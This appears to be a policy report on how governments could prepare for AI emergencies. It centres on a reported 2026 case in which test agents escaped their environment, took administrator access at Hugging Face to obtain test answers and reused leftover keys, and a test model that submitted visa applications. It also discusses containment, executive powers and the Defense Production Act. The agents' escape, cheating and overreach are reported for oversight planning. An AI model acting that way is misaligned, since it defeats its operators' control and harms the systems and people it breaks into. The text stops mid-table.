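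An official applying any such criteria needs facts that only the company may have. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) has a useful list of questions for the July case: how hard was the test environment to escape from, had the instructions pushed the models towards cheating, how long did the company take to notice, and is any of the harm still going on? A government could turn these into a one-page form and agree it with the companies now. Arnold and Llerena would also let a company under attack send a short notice first and the details later, which seems right because the same engineers would have to write the report and stop the attack.

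### Naming a lead agency

The three emergencies that Wasil and colleagues imagined would probably fall to different parts of the US government. Health agencies would have a large role in a biological attack, and the FBI in a theft, but no agency is obviously responsible for a model that escapes by itself. The three proposals in Congress by 23 July would also divide responsibility. One would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, another would put a new overseer of AI security in the Department of Commerce, and a third, which Senator Mark Warner had made before the disclosure, would have the National Security Agency test models before release. All three could pass, because they cover different jobs, but somebody would still have to coordinate the departments in an emergency.

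A plan also has to cover emergencies that turn out to be different from what they first seemed. From 16 to 20 July, the break-in looked like a crime by an unknown attacker, and the police were the right people to call. It then turned out to be a fault in a company's research programme as well, and the urgent question was whether other copies of the model were doing the same thing. The lead might sensibly have passed to an agency that understood the models. Such a handover goes badly when each agency believes that the other has taken over, or that neither should. A written rule could keep the first agency in charge until the second accepts the job in writing.

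*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" incidents beside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. The paper takes this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes on the scale of a major natural disaster or worse. That may read too much into one entry, since AI security incidents could also include fraud or leaked data, but the entry still gives Chinese officials a reason to ask who would respond. Britain's risk register, by contrast, treats AI as something that gradually affects other risks, and Wasil and colleagues found no AI risks in the US National Preparedness Report. These differences don't show which country would respond best, because a central plan can name a responsible body that has no one able to investigate an escaped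 model.

### Containing the system

In July, the agents went from one compromised machine to administrator access across several groups of Hugging Face's computers in less than 13 hours. No government could have assembled a response team in that time. Companies therefore have to handle the first hours of containment themselves, and governments should make sure beforehand that they are able to.

OpenAI acted quickly once it understood the problem, but finding every copy of the model took longer. In the first hours of 20 July, its staff disabled 311 software repositories the agents had used to exchange messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. By 23 July the company believed it had shut down all work involving that family of models. It stopped all training of the main model on 25 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down another version that was still running.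 A company with an up-to-date list of every copy, where it runs and who can stop it would presumably have needed less than nine days. Governments could ask companies to keep such a list. They would not necessarily hold it themselves, because a central list of powerful models would be very attractive to thieves.

Containment measures should become stronger as the danger grows. Staff might begin by watching a system more closely and isolating the machine it runs on. If that fails, they could cut off part of a network or deny the system computing power, and in the worst case ask other countries to do the same. The response also depends on the cause. Automatic cut-offs may be enough when several systems interact badly by accident. But if a system is resisting its operators, each gradual step could warn it, so it may be safer to take the strongest justified measure first. Emergency law determines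 who may order that measure.

In July, the ordinary security work of cancelling passwords, blocking connections and rebuilding computers was enough. That is mildly reassuring about similar incidents, but these agents were trying to get test answers and had no evident plan to survive. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of substantial resources before anyone notices. They recommend more research on containment methods, since nobody yet has a dependable one for the hardest case.

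Defenders also need access to the right tools before an attack. The safeguards that stop a model from helping criminals can also stop it from helping a company investigate an attack, as the House subcommittee leaders pointed out. Hugging Face used its own open-source models to reconstruct what had happened. OpenAI (2026) later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders fuller use of its models. Hospitals, banks and power companies could apply for such access in advance, which would give them time to learn how to use it and give the developer time to check who they are.

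### Telling the public

For several days, nearly everything the public knew about OpenAI's role came from OpenAI. Its first announcement described a partnership with Hugging Face to address a security incident. Timnit Gebru, who runs an AI research institute, called the announcement a masterclass in branding. Others compared OpenAI to a chemical company admiring its product for eating through the container. The company published a good deal, including a technical report in which it was frank about missed warnings, but nobody in government was ready to give a separate account.

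Later investigations were useful but narrow. The non-profits METR and Redwood Research examined how the agents had behaved between 26 June and 13 July, a period that excludes the warning signs in May. According to Mission Local, they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. A government with the power to investigate could set the terms itself. A government without that power could publish a standard set of questions and ask every company to let outside investigators answer them all.

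The White House became more secretive after the break-in. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported on 5 August that it was working with companies on undisclosed safety measures while lawmakers complained of an "ad-hoc" strategy. At a meeting early that month, officials showed companies a final framework for testing new models but did not let them photograph it. The framework had no process for companies to report incidents publicly, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Some secrecy is sensible while a software flaw remains unfixed, and a plan can allow for withholding technical details until then. The plan can still promise a first statement within a day, covering what officials know, what they don't know and what people should do.

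### Returning to normal

OpenAI made the most important recovery decision in the July case before most people had heard of it. It took Artifactory offline on 4 July and resumed testing on 7 July, and within days the agents were inside Hugging Face. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in storage, and used them to regain administrator access. The clean-up had dealt with the known break-in but had not removed those keys and code.

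A recovery plan should therefore specify what has to be true before work restarts, and who checks. OpenAI now approves each kind of work separately, with tighter limits on network access and more monitoring. That is sensible, but the company still decides when to restart its research, and it loses money while that research is stopped. An outside evaluator could check the clean-up first. Governments already accept this kind of delay in aviation, where an airline's sales department can't decide when a damaged aircraft returns to service. The harder problem is that a company may fear falling behind its rivals during the check, so the plan should set a time limit for it.

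### Bringing in experts quickly

Each of these steps needs people who understand frontier models, and governments don't employ many. Surge capacity is the ability to bring outside experts into government within days of an emergency. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, by O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, describes seven crises that could happen in the United States within two to five years, including AI-assisted attacks on essential services and the use of a model to design a biological agent. It finds that the federal government has capable teams, but they are often small and overstretched. Most of the expertise is in companies, universities and non-profits.

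Federal hiring usually takes months. An agency has to complete its ordinary recruitment process, and the new employee may then wait for a security clearance before seeing the evidence that makes the job urgent. Conflict-of-interest rules add to the delay, but they exist for a good reason. In the July break-in, the people who knew most about the models worked for OpenAI, and many of the next best experts worked for its competitors. An official who waives the rules in a hurry could let a rival's employee read OpenAI's secrets.

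Three existing mechanisms can speed up hiring. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow staff from universities, state governments and some non-profits. Agencies can also appoint experts and consultants for temporary work, and Schedule A lets them fill certain jobs without the usual competition. O'Brien and colleagues judge these mechanisms too slow and too limited for a crisis, and make six recommendations.

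| Recommendation | Delay or gap it addresses |
|---|---|
| List the AI security experts whom agencies already employ | Officials lose time looking for people who work down the corridor |
| Create a National AI Reserve Corps of experts with security clearance | Clearance takes too long once a crisis has begun |
| Sign contracts in advance that start only when needed | Negotiating terms delays the work |
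| Create or widen powers to hire from private companies | Present rules fit universities better than companies |
| Speed up clearance and match it to the risk of the job | Agencies apply inconsistent standards |
| Train federal recruiters in technical hiring | Recruiters can't easily judge specialist applicants |

The reserve corps is the most promising of these, because it completes the slowest step before an emergency, when delay does no harm. Members would need regular exercises and clear rules on which companies they may investigate. They would also need their employers' permission to leave at short notice, and an AI company in a crisis of its own might refuse. A reserve drawn mainly from universities and non-profits would avoid the worst conflicts, but its members would know less about the newest models. The contracts would be a cheap way to start, since an agency can sign one with a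 testing organisation this year and pay most of the money only if it needs the organisation's help.

Experts brought in during an emergency can't replace permanent staff, who have to know which expert to call, provide a desk and a secure computer, and explain what the minister needs by the evening. In July, OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike, outside lawyers and two research groups. It could use their help because its own staff could give them logs and answer their questions.

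### Writing the plan down and rehearsing it

Before the break-in, some people who work on AI policy had been planning for what they called a "February 2020" moment, when AI suddenly becomes the most important issue in politics. A memo written for an event in early 2026 urged every organisation in the field to choose the one to three crises it thought most likely and write a detailed checklist of tasks for each. Staff would update the checklists twice a year and use them to work out what to do in advance, such as getting to know the officials who would be involved. The memo gave the familiar reason that nobody has time to think afresh in a crisis.

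The author later wrote that some people had found plans inspired by the memo very helpful in responding to the July break-in. This is weak evidence, because it is second-hand and nobody compared these people with others who had no checklist. But checklists take little effort to write, and the method suits a government department as well as a campaign group. The author also warned against using a checklist too soon, since a false alarm would make everyone less willing to listen to the next one. A department can reduce this risk by making the first steps on its list quiet and reversible, such as calling in the testing team for the weekend.

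A tabletop exercise shows whether people can follow the plan. It can reveal that a telephone number is out of date, that two agencies both think they are in charge, or that no lawyer has read the relevant statute. These faults are common and easy to fix. In January 2025 the Center for AI Policy's exercise *Building Resilience to AI's Disruptions to Emergency Response* (2025) brought together public safety officials, federal agencies and AI experts to consider how AI could disrupt the emergency services. Plans should account for such disruption, because a response that relies on ordinary telephones and networks could fail if they do.

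RAND has run a series of exercises about the day after artificial general intelligence arrives. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on one called "Robot Insurgency", in which participants concluded that success would depend on work done before the crisis. They gave priority to rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, sturdier essential services and a detailed response plan. Their agreement is evidence of what experienced people find they lack when they have to decide quickly. It can't show that a plan would have worked, because the people who wrote the scenario also decided how the AI behaved.

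Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* relays an Axios report that, by October 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and others were also privately working through scenarios in which a rogue AI damages banks, communications, power or water. Private exercises can prepare a company's own staff, but they can't show whether the government would answer a company's call. A joint exercise would, and the first one could follow the July timeline. Officials could receive Hugging Face's report on the first morning without being told whose agent it was, and the organizers could time how long they took to find out.

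Exercises help only if somebody fixes the problems they reveal. Britain's 2016 pandemic exercises correctly identified several problems, but many of the resulting actions were still unfinished when COVID-19 arrived. The organisers of an AI exercise could schedule a follow-up before the first exercise takes place, and begin it by revisiting the faults found in the first.

### An option to slow automated research

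A plan that only allows for continuing or shutting down doesn't cover the case in which AI research is moving too fast for anyone to check. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter rests on three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that governments should build the option to slow it down. IFP (the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank) examined each claim and found that the first was the best supported.

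Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have said full automation could come by 2028. In a simple forecast, METR projects that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. The length of the software tasks that models can finish has been doubling about every seven months. In one open-ended AI safety project, Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement, against 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. That comparison involved only two people and came from the company that sells the models. There is less evidence that automation has already sped up AI progress. Anthropic's measurements suggest a new, steeper trend, but the research group Epoch AI saw no recent acceleration as of August.

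IFP considers the dangers plausible but hard to measure. If models improved very quickly, new abilities to attack computers or design viruses could arrive before any defence. People would oversee less of the research, and a company could keep to itself a model far stronger than anything the public or the government had. IFP also fears that, without a prepared alternative, a frightened public might demand something crude, such as a ban on new data centres, which would also block the computing power needed to solve other problems.

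The letter doesn't define pacing, so IFP proposes a definition in two steps. First, the government specifies which kinds of automated research are likely to be severely dangerous and sets a threshold. Second, if a company crosses that threshold, the government gives it incentives to move staff and computing power into safety research, stronger public defences or wider use of existing models. AI could still improve much faster than it does today. The aim is to prevent weekly jumps in hacking ability while leaving room for new medicines and other benefits.

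This is an if-then commitment, and its usual weakness is that someone has to set the threshold. IFP leaves that to later analysis and wants CAISI to write guidelines for managing rapid improvement. If the length of task that models can handle keeps doubling every seven months, it will more than triple during a one-year study. It would be better to set a provisional threshold, with a date for revising it, than to produce a careful one too late.

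IFP lists 23 preparatory measures and tries to choose ones that would be worthwhile even if automated research proved harmless. It proposes raising CAISI's budget to at least $84 million a year, more than eight times its present allocation, and having the White House clarify which agency does what. It also wants a group of government and industry bodies to develop ways of verifying what a data centre is used for. Verification matters most for an international agreement, because a country that slows down needs to know that others have done the same.

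Two parts of the programme conflict. IFP wants to tighten controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to extend the American lead over China, but it also wants to hold talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress. It argues that a longer lead would give the United States more time and leverage. China could just as easily conclude that the United States wants to slow everyone else down, and refuse to let anyone inspect its data centres. Research on verification is the safer first step, because both governments would need it for any agreement and can start it without trusting each other.

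## What can executives do without new laws?

Presidents, prime ministers and governors can start most of this preparation under powers they already hold. They run the departments that would write the plans, test the models and hire the experts. They have much less power over AI companies, where an emergency would probably begin.

An American president has six main tools. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest, starting with those that apply only to the government's own staff.

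| Tool | What a president can do with it | Legal limit |
|---|---|---|
| Internal orders and reorganisation | Name a lead agency, order plans and exercises, move teams | Binds officials only, and can't create powers that Congress has not granted |
| Budgets and hiring | Shift staff and existing money to AI work | Congress must have provided the money for that purpose |
| Procurement terms | Demand safeguards, reports or access from suppliers | Binds only companies that choose to sell to the government |
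| Voluntary agreements | Obtain early testing, audits or information | The company can withdraw |
| Private requests | Ask a company to delay a release or stop some research | The company can refuse, and officials may not use threats to suppress speech |
| Emergency statutes | Compel a company to supply goods, services or information | Each statute has its own purposes and conditions, and courts can intervene |

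The force of a request also depends on who makes it. A company can ignore a small office, but it will hesitate to refuse an agency that buys its products or decides how to classify its models.

### Orders, money and contracts

Internal orders are the fastest tool because officials have to carry them out. A president can put one agency in charge of AI emergencies, tell every department to hold an exercise by the spring, and dismiss an appointee who doesn't comply. But each order must be based on the Constitution or an act of Congress. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him because no law gave him that power. A president who told officials to switch off a private data centre would also have to name the law that allowed it.

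Executives are limited more by money than by authority. A president can temporarily assign staff from other agencies to CAISI, but Congress would have to approve the more than eightfold budget increase that IFP proposes. The president can more easily speed up hiring by widening existing recruitment programmes.

As a large customer, the government can also put conditions in its contracts. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Pentagon 180 days to write "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts, so that suppliers could not add restrictions. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Officials could also use contracts to prepare for a crisis, for example by requiring a supplier to report an escaped model within a day or to send engineers to an annual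 exercise.

Courts have limited how far a president can use contracts to pursue aims beyond the purchase itself. When President Biden required federal contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19, several courts blocked the rule because they doubted that a law on efficient purchasing authorized it. A clause about the safety of the AI system the government is buying would be much easier to defend.

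### The signing that Trump cancelled

The main American example of executive action on frontier models began when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company kept it from the public and gave it to selected organisations to repair their systems. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the head of the Federal Reserve called in the leaders of large banks to warn them. Bessent later played an unusually large part in the White House's AI policy.

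Officials then drafted an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked version as about as mild as a serious response could be. Most of it concerned the government's own computers. The disputed part would have let developers voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before release.

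On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch President Trump sign the order the next afternoon. It cancelled the signing about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already in the air. Trump said he disliked parts of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had called him that morning without telling other officials. Sacks reportedly passed on the industry's fear that a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement in practice.

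That fear had some basis, because a company that joined a 90-day review would release its models later than a rival that did not. It was also unclear whether CAISI could handle the work. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, if every developer used the full 90 days, about six models would have been under review at any time. A 30-day window would reduce that to about two.

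Frazier and Rozenshtein thought an agreed process was worth its drawbacks. They argued that without one, the government would still get access to models, but through private channels and on terms that changed from case to case. They also warned that a White House under pressure after an AI attack would improvise indiscriminate rules. Hugging Face was attacked seven weeks later, but by December the administration had not imposed the kind of rules they feared. If anything, it did too little in public.

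The president's supporters disagreed. Days before the cancelled ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 figures from Trump's political movement had called for compulsory testing. On 2 June, Trump signed a version of the order that cut the access period to 30 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access*. Bessent's side got its order, with a much shorter delay as a concession to Sacks's side.

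### What Executive Order 14409 requires

Nearly all the firm instructions in the official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), are for federal officials.

| Who must act | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defense secretary) and the committee for national security systems | Put the cyber defence of military and classified systems first | 30 days |
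| Homeland Security, through CISA | Issue binding directives to protect civilian federal networks, and help bodies such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools | 30 days |
| Treasury, with the NSA, CISA and others | Set up a clearinghouse where government and companies coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs | 30 days |
| Budget office | Look for existing grants that could pay for AI tools that detect flaws | 30 days |
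| Personnel office | Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force | 60 days |
| Treasury, the NSA and CISA, consulting others | Create a classified test of models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for early access | 60 days |

The budget office's task shows how funding limits what an executive order can do. Trump could tell officials to search for unspent grants but could not create new grants, and the whole order is "subject to the availability of appropriations".

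Under the framework for early access, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model", based on a threshold set by the director of the NSA. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The two sides can then choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run essential services, to use the model before everyone else.

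In the official text, the 30 days come before the developer plans to release the model to *other trusted partners*, not before public release, as many summaries say. The government can therefore see the model before the partners do, and the public may wait longer than 30 days. This order makes sense if the aim is to repair software before attackers can use the model, but it gives officials a say in who gets early access.

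The order has two large gaps. The threshold measures only hacking ability, so a model that is poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon might not qualify. The access period is tied to release, so it could miss models that are still being tested internally, as the models that attacked Hugging Face were.

Trump also told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The main hacking offences require a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally, so they are easier to apply to a criminal gang than to a developer whose models break in by themselves.

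### What the ban on licensing leaves open

Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing "in this section" authorises a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit to develop, publish, release or distribute a model. Officials therefore can't cite the framework as authority for a licence. Although the section is often described as a ban on mandatory licensing, it doesn't prevent Congress from passing a licensing law, an agency from using a power it has under another law, or a president from signing a different order.

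The clause also covers only licences and similar permissions, not incident reports, security standards, audits or the withdrawal of a model already on sale. An agency would still need a statute to impose any of these, because their omission from the prohibition does not authorise it to act.

Companies can decline to take part without penalty, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order*, but lawyers soon began to treat the framework as something to plan around. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggested that developers consider allowing time for it in their release schedules, and noted that it could become a foundation for more substantial oversight. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but describes the classified benchmarks and the review period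 as significant institutions. Sacks was therefore right that a voluntary process can gain influence. Whether that is a fault depends on whether one thinks the government should have any settled role before a model is released.

Officials finished the unpublished framework by the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not say who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. On 9 September, 28 organisations, from Americans for Prosperity on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left, asked Trump to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They accepted that some details might have to stay secret, but argued that Congress could not sensibly write rules for frontier AI without seeing the administration's own. They also objected that a framework shown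 only to the largest companies could favour those companies.

Because the process is secret, a hospital or a small AI company can't prepare for its part in it. The government could publish the steps, the responsible offices and the time limits while keeping the test questions and the threshold classified.

### The September accord and the task force

By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that models under test had reached outside systems. Trump's answer was a voluntary agreement. On 29 September he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being his preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

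1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and makes sure they don't enter other systems unexpectedly.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

Banks and large public companies arrange their controls in much the same way. The scheme lets a warning reach the board by more than one route, which might have mattered at OpenAI, where staff had seen signs of trouble two months before the Hugging Face attack. Its weakness is that everyone in the chain works for the company or is paid by it.

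The accord creates no new legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding" and it allows that governments may eventually turn its measures into law. Basu (2026) reports differing reactions in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start". Sacks, who was not a signatory, said the companies were accepting responsibility for AI safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models, is not listed as a signatory.

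On 4 October, Trump named the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, the head of the personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). A president can create such a body quickly. It has no power of its own over companies, but it can settle arguments between departments, which was badly needed. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes the Cabinet's factions as fiercely divided.

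The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. That started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the members asked the president's science advisers for a report on three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and essential services, biosecurity and other technology with military uses, and the control of models. They did not discuss new laws or rules.

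Michael is to build a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). The system could become the office that was missing in July, when no official could connect OpenAI's troubles with Hugging Face's. In the week of the meeting, the leaders told companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

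### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the deadlines they agreed to. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

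Deadlines make a promise easier to check. In January, anyone will be able to ask Meta or Nvidia for the name of its auditor. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and a company can meet the first deadline by signing a contract. Anthropic and OpenAI, which already host outside evaluators, may have to change very little.

None of this legally binds the companies. The binding parts of the federal programme are the president's instructions to his own officials and any contracts companies have signed with agencies. The companies' compulsory duties come chiefly from state laws, such as California's SB 53, and from the EU.

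A voluntary promise can have legal consequences. The FTC, whose chairman helps lead the task force, can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has often done so when firms broke their own published privacy policies. A company that advertised an independent safety audit it had never commissioned would take a similar risk. The case would be harder if the company had done the audit badly, because the accord's wording is loose and the FTC would have to show that the claim misled customers.

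### A request to pause research

Of the steps executives can take without new laws, a private request leaves the least trace. In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, and to leave further work to a small team in contact with the agency (summarised in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research*, 2026). The companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found.

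The companies replied publicly on 5 December in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. The NSA therefore seems to have obtained some of the caution it wanted but not the halt, though the companies may have agreed to more in private. Two days earlier, the White House had said that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

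The NSA has tried a voluntary approach before. In the late 1970s its director, Bobby Inman, feared that academic work on cryptography would help foreign governments. In 1981 a panel of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA for comment before publication. The government relied on goodwill then for much the same reason as now: it has no general power to classify privately funded research, and a compulsory ban on publishing would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment.

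Refusing requests has become more awkward for AI companies, however, because the director of the NSA also decides which models count as covered frontier models. A company that annoys the agency in one matter may need its cooperation in another. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not use threats of government action to suppress speech, but it is hard to tell a threat from a firm request when neither side publishes the conversation. As a simple safeguard, agencies could put such requests in writing, with an end date, and send copies to the congressional intelligence committees.

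### What the Defense Production Act allows

Emergency statutes let a president compel a company to act. The one most likely to matter for AI is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War to let the president direct private industry for national defence. In February 2026 Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic.

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon ruled out using its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Hegseth wanted those limits removed, and on 24 February he met Amodei and gave the company until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the legal position depends on what the government demands.

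| Demand | Part of the Act | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on training, safety tests and model weights | Title VII, on gathering information | Biden used it for this in an order since rescinded |
| The existing model, ahead of other customers | Title I, priority orders | Well established and in regular use |
| The existing model without contractual limits on its use | Title I, priority or allocation orders | Contested |
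| A model retrained to remove its safeguards | Title I, compelled contracts | Doubtful, and may raise free speech questions |

The third demand was probably the one at issue. The government could say it wanted the same model on different terms, and the Act lets the president allocate services on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. Anthropic could answer that a Claude without usage limits is a product it doesn't sell to anyone, and the Act does not clearly let the government order a new product. Under the regulations, a company may normally reject an order for something it doesn't supply. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government, but presidents have barely used that power since the Korean War.

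Forced retraining would be harder to justify because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Rozenshtein compares it with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. One judge refused, finding that the government wanted a power Congress had chosen not to give it. The FBI relied on a weaker statute, so the comparison is only a guide to how judges may react.

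When Anthropic refused to give way, the Pentagon turned to another measure and formally labelled the company a supply-chain risk in March, which threatened its defence business. Anthropic sued. Hegseth's two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Claude as essential to national defence and the other treated its maker as a danger to it. Such threats can still work. Other AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms already, and the Act carries criminal penalties, so most companies would obey first and go to court afterwards.

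The least dramatic parts of the Act are the most useful for preparedness. Title VII could support a compulsory survey of how many copies of a powerful model a company runs and where. Priority orders could give a government team first access to computing power while it investigated an attack. It is much less clear that anyone could use the Act to stop a model from running. Congress wrote it to get things made and delivered, so a shutdown order would require stretching the little-used allocation power to cover a data centre.

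The Act also expires unless Congress renews it. The extension in force in February ran only through September 2026, so anyone planning to rely on the Act has to check whether Congress has extended it again.

Another statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, lets a president block transactions in response to a threat largely from abroad. It would suit a foreign government's theft of a model better than a model's escape from a laboratory in San Francisco. The Supreme Court has also become wary of broad readings of emergency law, and ruled in February 2026 that this Act does not let a president impose tariffs. Government lawyers could draft orders for a few AI emergencies now and mark where a court might object. They would then know which powers Congress still needed to grant.

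### Britain's committee and compact

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, is also using the powers of his office first. On 30 November he announced that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), also proposed an international agreement that humans must always remain in control of AI. Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to secure this "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

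A Cabinet committee has more force inside government than an American task force usually does. Ministers must publicly support its decisions or resign, and a prime minister who chairs it can settle a dispute between departments immediately. A committee could decide in one meeting who leads the response to an escaped model, but it could not make Anthropic hand over a model to AISI, because its decisions bind only the government.

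Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Burnham indicated international principles should come before a British AI bill. A parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September. One argument for waiting is that a country with few frontier developers gains more from common rules than from its own. But a G20 agreement needs the consent of both the United States and China, and even a signed compact of principles would give British officials no power to inspect or stop anything. Trump lacks the votes or the wish to pass many AI laws, but Burnham has a majority and is choosing to wait. He could pass a short bill on incident reports and access to models while the talks go on.

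The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets British ministers make temporary regulations with almost the force of an Act of Parliament when an event threatens serious damage to people, the environment or national security. The definition includes disruption to communications and to supplies of money, food, water and energy, so an AI attack on any of these could qualify. Ministers must show that the need is urgent and that existing law may not be enough. The regulations lapse after 30 days at most, and sooner if Parliament doesn't approve them within seven days of receiving them. Ministers did not use these powers even for COVID-19. For the first month of an AI emergency, they are still broader than any powers an American president clearly has, and drafting suitable regulations in advance would cost very little.

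### What a governor can do by order

A US governor's orders work much like a president's on a smaller scale. They bind state agencies and can set the terms on which the state buys AI. In September 2023, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed Executive Order N-12-23, directing agencies to study how generative AI could threaten the state's energy supply and to write guidelines for buying the technology. In early 2025, the governors of Texas, New York and Virginia banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from state devices. They could act within days because the devices belonged to the state, but they could not have imposed the ban on private companies in the same way.

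Governors also control their state's National Guard for most purposes. When hackers disabled St Paul's city computers in July 2025, Governor Tim Walz of Minnesota sent the Guard's cyber specialists to help. A governor could order Guard cyber specialists to train for an attack by AI agents, and have the state's emergency office agree in advance with power and water companies on whom to call.

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to counter state AI rules. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists that order among his main AI policies. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and federal lawyers have little to challenge in a governor's plans for the state's own agencies.

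Once a governor has declared an emergency, state law often allows much more. California's governor can commandeer private property if the state pays a reasonable price. Several leading AI companies have their headquarters in California, so this power might one day matter, although nobody has tried it on a data centre and a company would sue. Courts can also strike down such powers. In October 2020, during the pandemic, Michigan's Supreme Court struck down the 1945 law behind many of Governor Gretchen Whitmer's emergency orders, which had been in force for months. A governor who plans to rely on an old emergency law for AI could ask the state's attorney general now for a written opinion on it, and ask the legislature to fix any weaknesses before an emergency.

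## Does the capacity survive a change of leaders?

Presidents can sign and revoke executive orders quickly. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, then the main US order on AI, on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Officials often build capacity for an emergency that will come under a different leader, so much of its value depends on what that leader keeps. Trump kept more of the existing capacity than many people expected, though some of what he kept has since weakened.

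### What the 2023 order left behind

Biden's order required the Department of Homeland Security to study how AI could threaten essential services, the Department of Energy to develop ways of testing models, and the Commerce Department to write voluntary standards for industry. It also called for two rules that would have made companies report to the government. Both were unfinished when Biden left office, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI*.

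| Part of the order | State in January 2025 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
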